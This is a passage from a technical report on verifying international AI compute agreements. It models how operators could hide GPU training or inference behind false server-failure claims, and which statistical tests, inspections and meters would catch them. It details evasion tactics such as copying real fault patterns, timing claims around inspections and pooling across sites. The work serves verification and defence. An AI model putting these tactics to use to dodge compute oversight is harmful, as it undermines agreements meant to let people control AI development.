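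The inspectorate can recover some of the lost sensitivity by counting a failed switch as one event, provided that it also counts silent server-days.

Monitoring missing attestations may require two kinds of control chart. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) compares charts that track a moving average weighted toward recent counts. The ordinary chart works best when only the average count rises, but a modified chart works better when the counts also become more erratic, as they would if an evader disconnected servers in batches. The paper recommends running both when nobody knows which change to expect.

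### Updating the evidence every day

With a monthly count, the inspectorate has to wait until the end of the month even if the first two weeks look alarming. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out a test that updates the evidence after every observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, its original purpose was to judge batches of munitions while testing as few shells as possible.

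Suppose the inspectorate wants to know whether the operator has its usual 37 gaps a day or a 10% surplus, which would make 40.7. On a day with x gaps, it adds this amount to a running score:

x · ln(40.7 / 37) − (40.7 − 37) ≈ 0.0953x − 3.7

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that day's count. A day with 45 gaps adds 0.59 to the score, and a day with 30 subtracts 0.84. The inspectorate raises an alarm if the score reaches A, and clears the operator if it falls to B:

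A = ln[(1 − β) / α]

B = ln[β / (1 − α)]

Here α is the chance of flagging an honest operator and β is the chance of missing a real surplus. If α is 0.1% and β is 5%, A is 6.86 and B is −3.00. Under a 10% surplus, the score rises by an average of 0.179 a day, so the test takes about

(0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 3.00) / 0.179 ≈ 36 days

By then the operator would have made about 130 false claims. The test would clear an honest operator after about 17 days on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 63 days. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with these error rates needs fewer observations on average.

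That proof assumes independent observations, and TU Berlin warns that dependent ones can make the real error rates orders of magnitude higher than the target. For example, if the variance of the daily count is four times its mean and the inspectorate ignores this, the chance of flagging an honest operator rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Dividing the score by four roughly corrects for the clustering, but detection then takes about 140 days instead of 36.

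The test is also sensitive to errors in the baseline rate. If an honest operator's true rate is only 5% higher than the inspectorate believes, the test has about a 30% chance of flagging that operator. An inspectorate is unlikely to know any operator's rate to within 5%, given how much the rates in earlier sections vary.

Wald's test also assumes that any surplus began when the test did. An operator could behave honestly until the inspectorate cleared it and start cheating the next day. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, suits an unknown start date better. For the same 10% surplus, the inspectorate would update a total each day:

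new total = max(0, old total + x − 38.8)

An honest operator averages 37 gaps, so its total keeps falling back to zero. The total can't fall below zero, so a good year can't offset a later bad one. With a surplus of 10%, the total rises by about two a day. An alarm set so that an honest operator would trigger it about once in ten years would detect the surplus after about a month on average, again assuming independent faults.

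Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020), in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*, applied CUSUM to a French insurer's call centre, where the normal call rate changes by the half-hour. Whether a day was a weekday or a Saturday explained nearly 97% of the variation in daily calls. They warn that a seasonal shift can amplify or hide a real change if the expected rate doesn't account for it. A data centre may have more faults in hot weather and more restarts after monthly software updates, so the expected figure of 38.8 should vary with the calendar too.

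### Spreading false claims over a year

An evader that is in no hurry can make its false claims a few at a time. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, studied the same problem for nuclear material, which an operator might divert in instalments. They assumed normally distributed measurement errors, a fixed amount to divert and no reward for early detection. Under those conditions, the inspector's best test uses only the total loss over the whole period and ignores when the losses occurred.

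A monthly count of gaps is close enough to a normal distribution for the result to be a useful guide. Over a year, the operator should have about 13,500 gaps with a standard deviation of 116, so a three-sigma alarm would sound at a surplus of 2.6%, compared with 9% for the monthly alarm. With the clustering described above, both thresholds double.

The annual test is slow, and errors in its baseline don't shrink with time as chance variation does. If the inspectorate's estimate of the normal rate is 5% too low, an honest operator will trigger the annual alarm almost every year. Avenhaus and Zamir also found that when early detection has value, the inspector should be ready to raise an alarm partway through the period. An inspectorate would benefit from running CUSUM and the annual count together.

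Very large operators are harder to monitor this way. An operator with a million GPUs would expect 11,100 gaps a month, and clustering could raise the standard deviation to about 210. The covert project's 417 false claims a month would then increase the count by only two standard deviations. Large nuclear plants pose the same problem. Frey, Bakel and colleagues write in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* that inspectors at plants the size of Rokkasho in Japan would be unlikely to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, even with the most optimistic current accounting methods.

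Nuclear agreements, however, don't depend on accounting alone. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures among the strongest verification systems in wide use, which combine accounting with inspections, surveillance or satellites. That record can't include undetected failures, but it suggests that an agreement can work despite weak statistical tests if it has other sources of evidence.

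### Patterns within the gaps

The total leaves out much of the information about each gap. The next table lists six patterns that an inspectorate could test for and, for each one, a cause other than evasion that would produce the same pattern.

| Pattern | What might suggest evasion | Honest cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Many gaps end just before a repair deadline | Parts arrive or technicians visit on a fixed schedule |
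| Hour of day | Gaps begin when few staff are present | The operator installs updates overnight |
| Position in the building | Silent servers are close together and share fast links | A switch, power feed or cooling unit has failed |
| Repeat failures | The same servers keep going silent | They are lemons with a fault nobody has found |
| Return of the chip | Chips disappear and different ones replace them | The manufacturer has replaced broken boards |
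| Timing of announced inspections | Gaps become rarer just before each visit | Staff finish repairs and postpone maintenance before visitors arrive |

The pattern of gaps can reveal false claims even when the total does not. Suppose an operator adds 60 false claims in a month, all for gaps beginning between midnight and 6 am. The total is 1,170, below the alarm threshold of 1,210. If honest gaps begin evenly through the day, about 293 of the 1,170 should fall in those six hours. The inspectorate would find about 338, which is three standard deviations more than expected.

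Gaps with innocent causes probably don't begin evenly across the day, because technicians tend to switch servers off for repair during working hours and many operators schedule updates for the night. The inspectorate would have to compare the times when gaps begin with the operator's own history, and exclude any maintenance that the operator announced in advance.

Gap lengths can be less revealing. If those 60 false claims were all for three-day gaps, they would make up 5.1% of the month's gaps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of lengths, compares the share of gaps shorter than each possible length with the normal share and measures the largest difference. With 1,170 gaps and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that difference would have to reach 5.7 percentage points, so the test would miss the false claims. Counting only gaps of almost exactly three days could work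 better, but the inspectorate would need a reason to check that length.

Repeated failures of the same server are unlikely to be chance, but they are weak evidence of evasion. If faults struck servers at random, only one or two of the 12,500 would fail three or more times in a month. An inspectorate would see many more than that at an honest data centre, because defective servers ("lemons") are common. An evader might deliberately use a lemon for secret work, since inspectors could attribute its missing attestations to its history of faults.

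Position matters most for jobs that need several servers. These jobs run best on servers with fast links between them, which are usually neighbours, so an evader can't scatter its false failures around the building without slowing the work. A broken switch also stops neighbouring servers from reporting, but the inspectorate can check whether every server behind the switch stopped. An evader that wanted only ten of the switch's 32 servers would have to stop the other 22 from reporting as well, or leave them reporting through equipment it claimed was broken.

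The return of the original chip is stronger evidence against smuggling than against secret computing. A smuggler has to take the chip away for good, but an operator can put it back after three days of hidden work.

Testing whether an operator times its false claims around announced inspections takes several visits. Suppose an operator normally adds 3.7 false claims a day but stops for the week before each visit. It would have about 259 attestation gaps that week instead of its usual 285, a drop of only 1.5 standard deviations. Over ten visits, the combined drop would be almost five standard deviations. An honest operator that froze maintenance before each visit could produce the same result, so the inspectorate should exclude planned maintenance from the comparison.

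### Fifty clusters and seven tests

Running more tests finds more evaders but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the inspectorate monitors 50 clusters of this size and applies the count test and all six pattern tests to each one every month. That makes 4,200 tests a year. At the false-alarm rate of a three-sigma test, 0.135%, the inspectorate should expect 5.7 false alarms a year even if every operator is honest. The chance of a year without any is about 0.3%.

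The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% a year, each test could have a false-alarm rate of only

0.05 / 4,200 ≈ 0.000012

This raises the threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 4.2, and the monthly count alarm from 1,210 to about 1,250. If faults cluster, the alarm would be about 1,390. Whenever the inspectorate adds a test that reveals little, an evader can therefore do more without triggering an alarm.

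If an alarm leads only to a request for records, the inspectorate may prefer to limit the share of its alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does this by ranking the tests by p-value, the chance that an honest operator would produce a result at least as extreme. With 350 tests in a month and a target of 10% of alarms being false, the inspectorate compares the smallest p-value with 0.1/350, the next with 0.2/350, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit and flags that result and all those ranked before it.

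When several clusters are cheating, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more sensitive than the Bonferroni correction. The fifth-smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014, whereas Bonferroni would require it to be below 0.0003. The procedure's limit on the false discovery rate may not hold if the tests on one cluster overlap, as a count test and a night-time test would.

Comparing clusters can also protect honest operators. If gaps rise in all 50 clusters in the week after a driver update, the update is a much better explanation than 50 simultaneous decisions to cheat.

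The inspectorate should also add up the results for clusters under the same control. Suppose a state runs ten clusters and adds 50 false claims a month to each. No single cluster would be likely to trigger an alarm, but the state's total would be 500 above the expected 11,100. That is 4.7 standard deviations if faults are independent, and about 2.4 if they bunch together as before.

### When false gaps look like real ones

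All of these pattern tests need false gaps to differ from real ones. Let f(x) be the probability that a real gap has a certain set of features x, such as its length, hour and position, and let g(x) be the same probability for a false gap. The likelihood ratio is

g(x) / f(x)

An operator has years of records of its own faults. If it picks one of those faults at random and copies its length, hour and position, then g equals f and the ratio is 1 for every gap. These features then leave the inspectorate's odds unchanged, no matter how many gaps it collects or how sophisticated its software is.

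Imperfect copying can work nearly as well as perfect copying. Suppose 25% of real gaps and 40% of false ones begin at night, and 1 claim in 11 is false. About 26.4% of all gaps then begin at night. With the error rates used earlier, a sequential test of the hour alone would need about 13,000 gaps, or more than ten months of data, to detect the rise from 25%. The false claims also add 10% to the number of gaps, which the count test would detect in 36 days.

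The evader must therefore control its total too. It sees its own faults before the inspectorate does, so it could add false claims only in months with few real faults. In a month with 1,060 real gaps, it could add 140 and stay below the alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir consider a similar option for nuclear operators, which can abandon a diversion when the first reading is too high.

An operator that topped up its fault count every month could make about 100 false claims a month without setting off the monthly count test. But its totals would all be close to 1,200, whereas an honest operator's would vary by 33 or more. An inspectorate should therefore look for too little variation as well as too much. A CUSUM test would also detect the steady surplus within weeks.

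The safest approach for an evader is to keep the total number of gaps unchanged. It could quietly fix unreliable servers and replace the missing faults with false ones, as described earlier, or it could exploit real faults. When one GPU fails and the operator disconnects the whole server, the other seven GPUs could spend the next three days on secret work. Because the fault is real, the gap would not raise the total.

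Statisticians have a general account of this problem. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reason that data are missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three categories that grew out of this work, which translate easily to attestations:

- Data are *missing completely at random* if every report has the same chance of being lost. A network that dropped 1% of all reports regardless of the server would do this.
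- They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the inspectorate can see. Old servers may fail more often, for example, but the inspectorate knows how old they are.
- They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing information itself. An operator that disconnects a server because it is about to run a banned job creates this kind of gap.

The reports that arrive can't show which category applies. Suppose a server's GPUs run at 60% on every day that it reports. On the days it doesn't report, they could have been idle or running at full load. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who don't answer, and they often deal with it by following up with a random sample of them. The equivalent for attestations is to check a random sample of claimed failures.

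### Choosing the alarm when the operator responds

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the data don't depend on the choice of test, but an evader who knows that the alarm threshold is 1,210 will aim to stay below it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as a hypothesis test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. The inspector chooses how many false alarms to accept, and the inspected party chooses whether and how to cheat.

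Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version simple enough to solve by hand. The operator gets nothing for complying, loses f if it suffers a false alarm, loses b if the inspector catches it cheating and gains d if it cheats successfully. With α and β as before, it will comply if

−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ

The left side is the expected cost of false alarms to an honest operator. The right side is the expected result of cheating.

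Suppose that success is worth 10, getting caught costs 30 and a false alarm costs 1. These values are invented. The condition becomes

1 − β > (10 + α) / 40

so the inspectorate needs to catch only slightly more than 25% of evasions to make cheating unprofitable. If it raised the penalty from 30 to 90, about 10% would be enough. It can then set a higher alarm and trouble fewer honest operators, provided that the operator believes it will impose the penalty.

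The next table shows where the monthly alarm would have to be set for evaders that add different numbers of false claims. It assumes independent faults and a penalty of 30.

| False claims added each month | Alarm needed to deter the operator | Chance of a false alarm each month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1,230 gaps | 0.01% |
| 67 | About 1,200 gaps | 0.4% |
| 33 | About 1,165 gaps | 5% |
| 0 (false claims replace real faults) | No useful level | 26% |

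The table keeps the gain at 10 throughout, although an evader would normally gain less from fewer false claims. It still shows how quickly false alarms increase as the evader makes its false claims harder to detect.

In the bottom row, false claims are indistinguishable from real faults, so the test catches an evader no more often than it flags an honest operator. Deterring evasion would require calling an alarm in 26% of months, chosen without reference to the data. Avenhaus and Zamir describe the same limiting case, in which the inspector has no real test and just decides whether to call an alarm. Nobody would sign an agreement that punished honest operators about three times a year.

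The inspectorate may also gain by committing to a false-alarm rate before the operator acts. In Avenhaus and Zamir's model, there is no equilibrium in which the operator always complies. If it did, the inspector could avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm, and the operator could then cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that if the inspector credibly announces the right false-alarm rate, the operator complies in equilibrium, because the inspector can't quietly relax the test afterwards.

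The inspectorate could therefore publish its false-alarm rate and penalties while keeping secret which gaps it will check. An operator would know that cheating was not worth the risk without learning which false claims would go unchecked.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

An evader can choose how long an attestation gap lasts and what hour it starts without giving anything up, so tests of these features mainly catch careless evaders. A test is still useful against a careful evader if imitating an honest operator would cost the evader money, require someone else's help or reduce how much secret work the evader can do.

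Counting missing attestations over a long period makes evasion somewhat costly. To make false fault claims without raising the total, an operator has to prevent real faults by paying for better cooling, earlier replacements and more testing. Checking where the gaps occur also makes it harder to hide large jobs, because spreading a job across scattered servers to avoid a cluster of gaps slows the work. Faking physical evidence costs even more, because each claimed board failure requires another broken board.

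Readings from a sealed power meter may be the hardest evidence to fake. If the meter would show a server at full load in 90% of evasions disguised as power failures but in only 1 of every 1,000 genuine power failures, the likelihood ratio for a full-load reading is 900. If 1 in 1,000 attestation gaps is an evasion, one such reading would raise the probability of evasion to about 47%.

A careful evader would claim network faults instead, because a server with a broken management link keeps drawing power. That would move all its false claims into a much smaller category. Based on the Alibaba figure given earlier, the operator should have about seven management-link failures a month. Ten false claims would not stand out among 1,110 gaps of all kinds, but they would raise the number of link failures from 7 to 17. A count that high would occur by chance in only about 1 month in 1,000.

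Servers that still have power also stop sending attestations when a token expires or the reporting program hangs, and an evader could claim either fault. If honest operators had 100 such gaps a month from all causes, a three-sigma alarm would go off at about 130, or higher if the faults clustered. An evader could still hide far fewer gaps than with an alarm set at 1,210. But nobody has published a count of these gaps, so an inspectorate would have to measure them before choosing a threshold.

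## How much computing could be hidden among claimed failures

Each alarm described in the last section would miss some false claims of failure, and an inspectorate needs to know how much computing those claims could hide. It can calculate an upper bound by assuming that the operator makes every false claim it can without setting off the alarm, and that every server it claims to have lost runs continuously until it reappears.

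### From false claims to hidden operations

At any moment, the number of GPUs working behind false claims is

hidden GPUs = surplus claims per day × GPUs per server × days per claimed outage

The surplus is the number of claimed failures minus the number of real faults. This is the earlier silent-share calculation applied only to the false claims.

Epoch AI puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. Training jobs run well below the peak. If a job gets 40% of it, one H100 does

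0.4 × 989 × 10¹² × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

Take an operator with 100,000 H100s, 37 real hardware faults a day and outages of three days. Suppose the inspectorate has overestimated the fault rate and accepts 74 claims a day as normal. The operator can then add 37 false claims a day, which hide

37 × 8 × 3 = 888 GPUs

or 0.9% of the fleet. In 90 days, these GPUs could do about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

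If the inspectorate knows the true failure rate exactly and uses the monthly three-sigma alarm, the operator can add only about 100 false claims a month, or 3.3 a day. Those claims would hide 80 GPUs, which could do about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in 90 days.

Even 80 GPUs is more than an operator could expect to hide for long. At 100 false claims a month, the alarm would sound in about half of all months, so the operator would have only a 1 in 8 chance of going three months without an alarm. At 50 false claims a month, that chance would be about 80%, but the operator would hide only 40 GPUs.

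The large covert project from earlier sections needed 120,000 GPU-days, which would take about four and a half months with 890 hidden GPUs and over four years with 80.

### Errors in the baseline outgrow chance

The difference between 890 and 80 comes entirely from what the inspectorate knows about the fault rate, and it widens as fleets grow. If a fleet becomes ten times larger, the chance variation in its monthly fault count grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A mistake in the baseline rate applies to every server, so the surplus it permits grows tenfold. The table shows how many GPUs chance variation and a baseline mistake could each hide if outages last three days.

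| GPUs in the fleet | Hidden by chance variation alone | Hidden by a baseline 10% too high | Hidden by a baseline twice the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 9 | 89 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 89 | 890 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 890 | 8,900 |

For a small operator, the inspectorate gains most from a longer test, which averages out good and bad months. For a large one, it gains more from measuring the baseline failure rate accurately, because once a fleet passes about 320,000 GPUs, a baseline that is 5% too high can hide more computing than chance variation in failures.

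An inspectorate could easily make errors much larger than 5%. Epoch AI derives a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from all 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. For 100,000 GPUs, that is 48 failures a day, compared with 37 if we count only the interruptions that Meta blamed on hardware. An inspectorate that assumed 48 when the true number was 37 would leave room for 264 hidden GPUs, over three times as many as chance variation would.

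Measuring the baseline failure rate too early could let an operator hide more computing. Reka's provider A had at least 11 failures per 1,000 server-days in its early weeks and 1.7 once it had settled. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs kept a baseline of 11 after its true rate had fallen to 1.7, it could make 116 false failure claims a day. Those claims would hide about 2,800 GPUs, which could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

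### How large a model that could train

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for verifying rules on large training runs and lists the computing needed to train some well-known models. The next table shows how long the hidden GPUs, still running at 40% of peak speed, would take to do the computing for two of those models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and for some larger amounts.

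| Training run or limit | Operations | With 890 hidden GPUs | With 80 hidden GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 days | 4 months |
| A limit of 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 33 days | 1 year |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks | 2.6 years |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 11 months | 10 years |
| 16,384 H100s for 54 days, as in the Llama 3 run | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years | 30 years |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 28 years | 310 years |

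The EU threshold comes from the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Passing the threshold is legal but brings extra duties for the developer. An agreement meant to stop dangerous training might well set a lower limit, and at 10²⁴ operations the doubled baseline would be a serious problem within five weeks.

Neither hidden fleet could keep up with the leading developers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that frontier development was already approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. If an agreement only has to prevent a secret project from overtaking the frontier, claimed failures at one operator are a minor worry.

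That becomes less reassuring over time if the agreement holds everyone below a fixed level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations could train a model that would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ today. Chips are also getting faster. Shavit's estimate of how many inspectors the world would need allows for future chips about three times as fast as an H100. With those, 890 hidden GPUs could do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep reducing the surplus it tolerates, even if the server failure rate did not fall.

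### Longer outages, clustered faults and several sites

The number of hidden GPUs is proportional to the length of outage that the inspectorate will accept.

| Length of each claimed outage | Baseline twice the true rate | True rate known, monthly alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 300 | 27 |
| 3 days | 890 | 80 |
| 7 days | 2,100 | 190 |

If a well-run operator can replace a server within a day, as Epoch AI assumes, the inspectorate could ask for an explanation after one day, which would cut the bound by two-thirds. But an operator that has to wait weeks for parts would find that rule very hard to meet.

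A test that counts only failures gives an operator a reason to exaggerate how long each one lasts, so the inspectorate should also count silent server-days. Suppose the lengths of real outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three days. The monthly total of silent server-days then has a standard deviation of about 141, and a three-sigma alarm leaves room for 424 false server-days, equivalent to 113 GPUs. That is somewhat more than the 80 GPUs that three-day false claims could hide from a test of failure counts alone, but the operator can no longer hide more by claiming longer outages.

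Claims that a server has failed permanently are the most dangerous, because the hidden GPUs accumulate. At 100 such claims a month, an operator would gain 27 GPUs a day and have 2,400 after 90 days. By then, those GPUs could have performed 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than would be possible with three-day outages under the doubled baseline. The monthly alarm would be no more likely to sound than before. Inspecting broken boards would limit this, since the operator would have to show inspectors eight dead GPUs for every claim.

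In the last section's example, clustered faults doubled the number of extra failures that could be claimed without triggering the monthly alarm, which raises the bound on hidden GPUs from 80 to 160. The bound stays at 890 under the doubled baseline, because clustering doesn't change the average failure rate.

A single false claim about shared equipment could hide a lot of computing. Suppose an operator says that a flood has disabled 250 servers for 30 days. If the inspectorate counted this as one event, it would never raise an alarm, yet their 2,000 GPUs could do 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The inspectorate should therefore check every outage above a certain size individually. Shavit similarly proposes that if many chips with one owner are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the authorities should investigate whether the owner is lying.

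Several sites can also combine their hidden chips. Shavit describes a government making many firms each contribute a small share, so that an audit of any one firm finds little. The proposed remedy is to treat all the owners as one. Ten operators with 100,000 GPUs each could hide 800 between them if the inspectorate tested each operator alone, but only about 250 if it tested their combined count. Combining the counts doesn't correct a bad baseline. If all ten baselines were twice the true rate, the operators could hide 8,900 GPUs and do 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly as much as the Llama 3 run in the table.

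As the last section noted, an operator can also exploit a real failure by using the seven healthy GPUs in a server when the eighth fails. With 37 faults a day and three-day outages, that could be as many as 777 GPUs at a time, even if the operator never makes a false claim and the inspectorate knows the fault rate perfectly. The real number would be lower because some faults disable the whole server, but it could still easily exceed the 80 GPUs hidden by chance variation. The remedy is to excuse only the failed GPU from reporting, and to require the others to resume once the server has restarted.

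### What a hidden training run would still need

All these figures are calculated as if hidden GPUs work as well as declared ones. In practice, hidden GPUs would do less work, though some of the obstacles are smaller than they look.

Training needs fast links between chips. The eight GPUs in an H100 server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, according to Shavit, while Epoch AI uses a figure of 50 gigabytes a second for links between servers. A hidden job on 111 servers would depend on the slower links, as any large training run does, and a server reported as failed is probably still plugged into the same network as its neighbours. Scattering the servers around a building would slow training somewhat but not prevent it.

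*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the much harder task of training one model across 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s. It suggests that a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than training in one place. The 30% is illustrative rather than measured, but a job inside one building should have a smaller overhead. A 30% overhead would reduce the 890 GPUs' 90-day total from 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to 2.1 × 10²⁴.

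The hidden job would also have to keep moving between servers. If each claim lasts three days, 37 servers must return to declared work every day and 37 others must replace them. Epoch AI estimates that reloading the Llama 3 model after a failure took about five minutes. If the operator swapped servers one at a time, at five minutes each, the job would lose about three hours a day, or 13%, reducing the total to about 1.8 × 10²⁴. An operator could avoid the moves by keeping the same servers silent for longer, but then the gap lengths and repeat failures would look odd.

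Real faults would barely matter. At the Llama 3 rate, 111 servers would have one hardware fault every three days.

The hidden servers would draw up to 1.1 megawatts and give off the same amount of heat. That is less than 1% of the building's load, too little to stand out on its main meter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions thermal imaging as a possible way to confirm that a whole data centre is off. Thermal imaging would be useful against the false flood, but not against 111 warm servers among thousands of others.

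*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using meters on individual servers to add up the hours in which GPUs were active, then checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of them. An operator that claimed a network fault would still have to show what the server had been working on during the missing hours.

But this kind of accounting has its own errors. GPUs can work at anything from under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job, so an inspectorate can't easily tell how many hours the declared work should have taken. Training programs also repeat some calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might involve 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could exaggerate the difference. For 100,000 GPUs, an error of 1% in the accounts is 1,000 GPUs, more than an operator could hide within the doubled baseline. So meters would stop an operator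 from hiding work behind power failures, but the operator might then hide a similar amount in the declared jobs.

An operator that moves GPUs out of the building avoids the meters but needs another site with power and cooling. The 2,400 GPUs from false claims of permanent failure would need about 3 megawatts. That would probably deter most companies, but it is a weaker obstacle for a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which might make a hidden site easier to recognise.

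### Inference and small experiments

Many of these obstacles disappear if the operator wants to run a model it already has. Inference, or using a trained model to produce answers, needs much less communication between chips than training does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, and a smaller model can run on one server.

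Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the 80 hidden GPUs ran it at 10% of their peak speed, they would produce about 3.4 billion tokens a day. Each server could hold its own copy of the model, so the servers wouldn't need to exchange anything. When a claim expired, the operator could stop one copy and start another elsewhere.

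The paper's most promising way to block secret training is to divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This would not help here. Training requires sending far too much data between groups for the slow links to carry, but they could easily carry the text going in and out of a model.

A researcher could spread small experiments across false claims just as easily. Eight H100s can do about 8 × 10²⁰ operations in three days, enough to complete a modest test of a new training method within one gap. Over 90 days, 300 false claims could provide 300 separate tests instead of one run the size of GPT-3's. The results might improve a later, declared model, and nothing in that model would show where the idea had been tested.

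Power is the only obstacle that applies equally to all three uses. The need for a new site to house the chips matters less for small projects, because 80 GPUs fill only ten servers and draw about 100 kilowatts. An agreement that restricts inference or experiments therefore needs a much tighter limit on unexplained gaps, and depends more on individual meters, than one that restricts only large training runs.

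### How large an undeclared share is tolerable

Verification researchers mostly accept that some computing will go undetected. Shavit's system is meant for large training runs and explicitly excludes small ones. Its guarantee applies only to runs that use at least twice the permitted computing. Shavit argues that missing a smaller violation may have limited consequences because models improve slowly as computing increases.

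*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which also covers only large-scale work, warns that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise, and that power meters' error margins could hide small deployments. It recommends such outside measurements mainly where a small undeclared share isn't a major concern. Such a share is most likely to be tolerable early in an agreement, before algorithms improve and chips become more numerous, or for longer if society gets better at withstanding the harm a rogue model could do.

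The 890 GPUs at one operator fall just short of the thousands that the paper counts as large-scale. But the paper also warns that a small violation in declared data centres and another in secret ones could add up to a large one. It suggests a buffer, such as setting the limit for each at half the overall limit. With an overall limit of 10²⁵, claimed failures could then hide no more than 5 × 10²⁴. The doubled baseline would stay within that for about five months.

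*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes a stricter view of small amounts. It doubts that an agreement could safely exempt data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, because sites may be able to pool them. Under its test, the operator must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A silent chip is unverified even if its fault is real, so under the doubled baseline the inspectorate would have to count all 1,780 or so silent GPUs and could subtract the real failures only after checking them.

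The two papers disagree mainly about how well scattered chips can work together, and that may change. In the meantime, inspectors can limit the undeclared share. Shavit calculates how many chips they would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a banned run within a month of its end, assuming every chip occasionally saved a record of the model it was training. For an owner of 100,000 chips, they would have to examine about 3,000 to catch a run the size of PaLM's and 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3's, because the smaller run uses fewer chips.

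If all the hidden work is behind claimed failures, those inspectors can choose from the claims instead of the whole fleet. Under the doubled baseline, half the claims are false, so five random checks have a 97% chance of finding a false one. With the known failure rate, 100 of a month's 1,210 claims are false, and it takes 35 checks to reach a 95% chance. At the earlier pace of 135 visits a year, five checks take about two weeks and 35 take about three months. By then, the hidden GPUs would have done around 4 × 10²³ operations under the doubled baseline and around 2.6 × 10²³ with the known failure rate.

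The totals are close because an operator that makes more false claims gets caught sooner. If only half the checks exposed a false claim, the totals would rise to about 9 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³, still below a limit of 10²⁴.

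## How tachographs, ankle monitors, smart meters and ship transponders handle the same problem

Lorry drivers, people wearing ankle monitors, electricity customers and ships' captains can all blame a missing record on the device that should have made it. The authorities that monitor them had to decide how to treat such claims long before anyone proposed monitoring AI chips. The rules for tachographs are especially detailed. Researchers have also estimated how often gaps in fishing vessels' transponder signals are deliberate.

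### How a tachograph labels its own errors

A tachograph records a lorry's speed, the distance it travels and its driver's hours, so that police can check whether the driver has rested enough. A motion sensor connected to the gearbox measures movement, and a unit in the cab stores the readings. To work illegally long hours without leaving a record, a driver has to make the tachograph record the lorry as parked while it is moving.

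The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) divides abnormal readings into "events", which may result from attempted fraud, and "faults", which may result from a malfunction. The EU's technical rules list 15 kinds of event and two kinds of fault, and the tachograph applies the labels automatically. These are the ones most relevant to missing attestations:

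| Signal | What triggers it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Power interruption | The sensor or cab unit loses power for more than 200 milliseconds | Event |
| Motion data error | Data from the sensor stops arriving or fails an authenticity check | Event |
| Motion conflict | The satellite receiver contradicts the motion sensor | Event |
| Missing position | The lorry has driven for more than three hours without a satellite position | Event |
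| Time conflict | The tachograph's clock and satellite time differ by more than a minute | Event |
| Card fault | The driver's identity card fails during use | Fault |
| Equipment fault | A part such as the sensor, printer or satellite receiver fails | Fault |

A tachograph's "event" and "fault" labels help a police officer decide which signals to look at first, but they don't establish the cause. A blown fuse interrupts the power, which counts as an event even though nobody cheated, while a driver who smashes the satellite receiver could produce a fault.

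An inspectorate could agree on a similar list with operators. They might classify it as a fault when one GPU drops off the bus while the other seven keep reporting, and as an event when a server stops attesting while its heartbeat continues. Neither label would carry a penalty, but a list agreed in advance would prevent an argument over every gap.

The rules also exclude some known innocent causes. The brief voltage drop when an engine starts doesn't count as a power interruption, and neither does anything that happens while a workshop is calibrating the device. For AI servers, the obvious equivalent is maintenance that the operator has announced.

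### Checking one sensor against another

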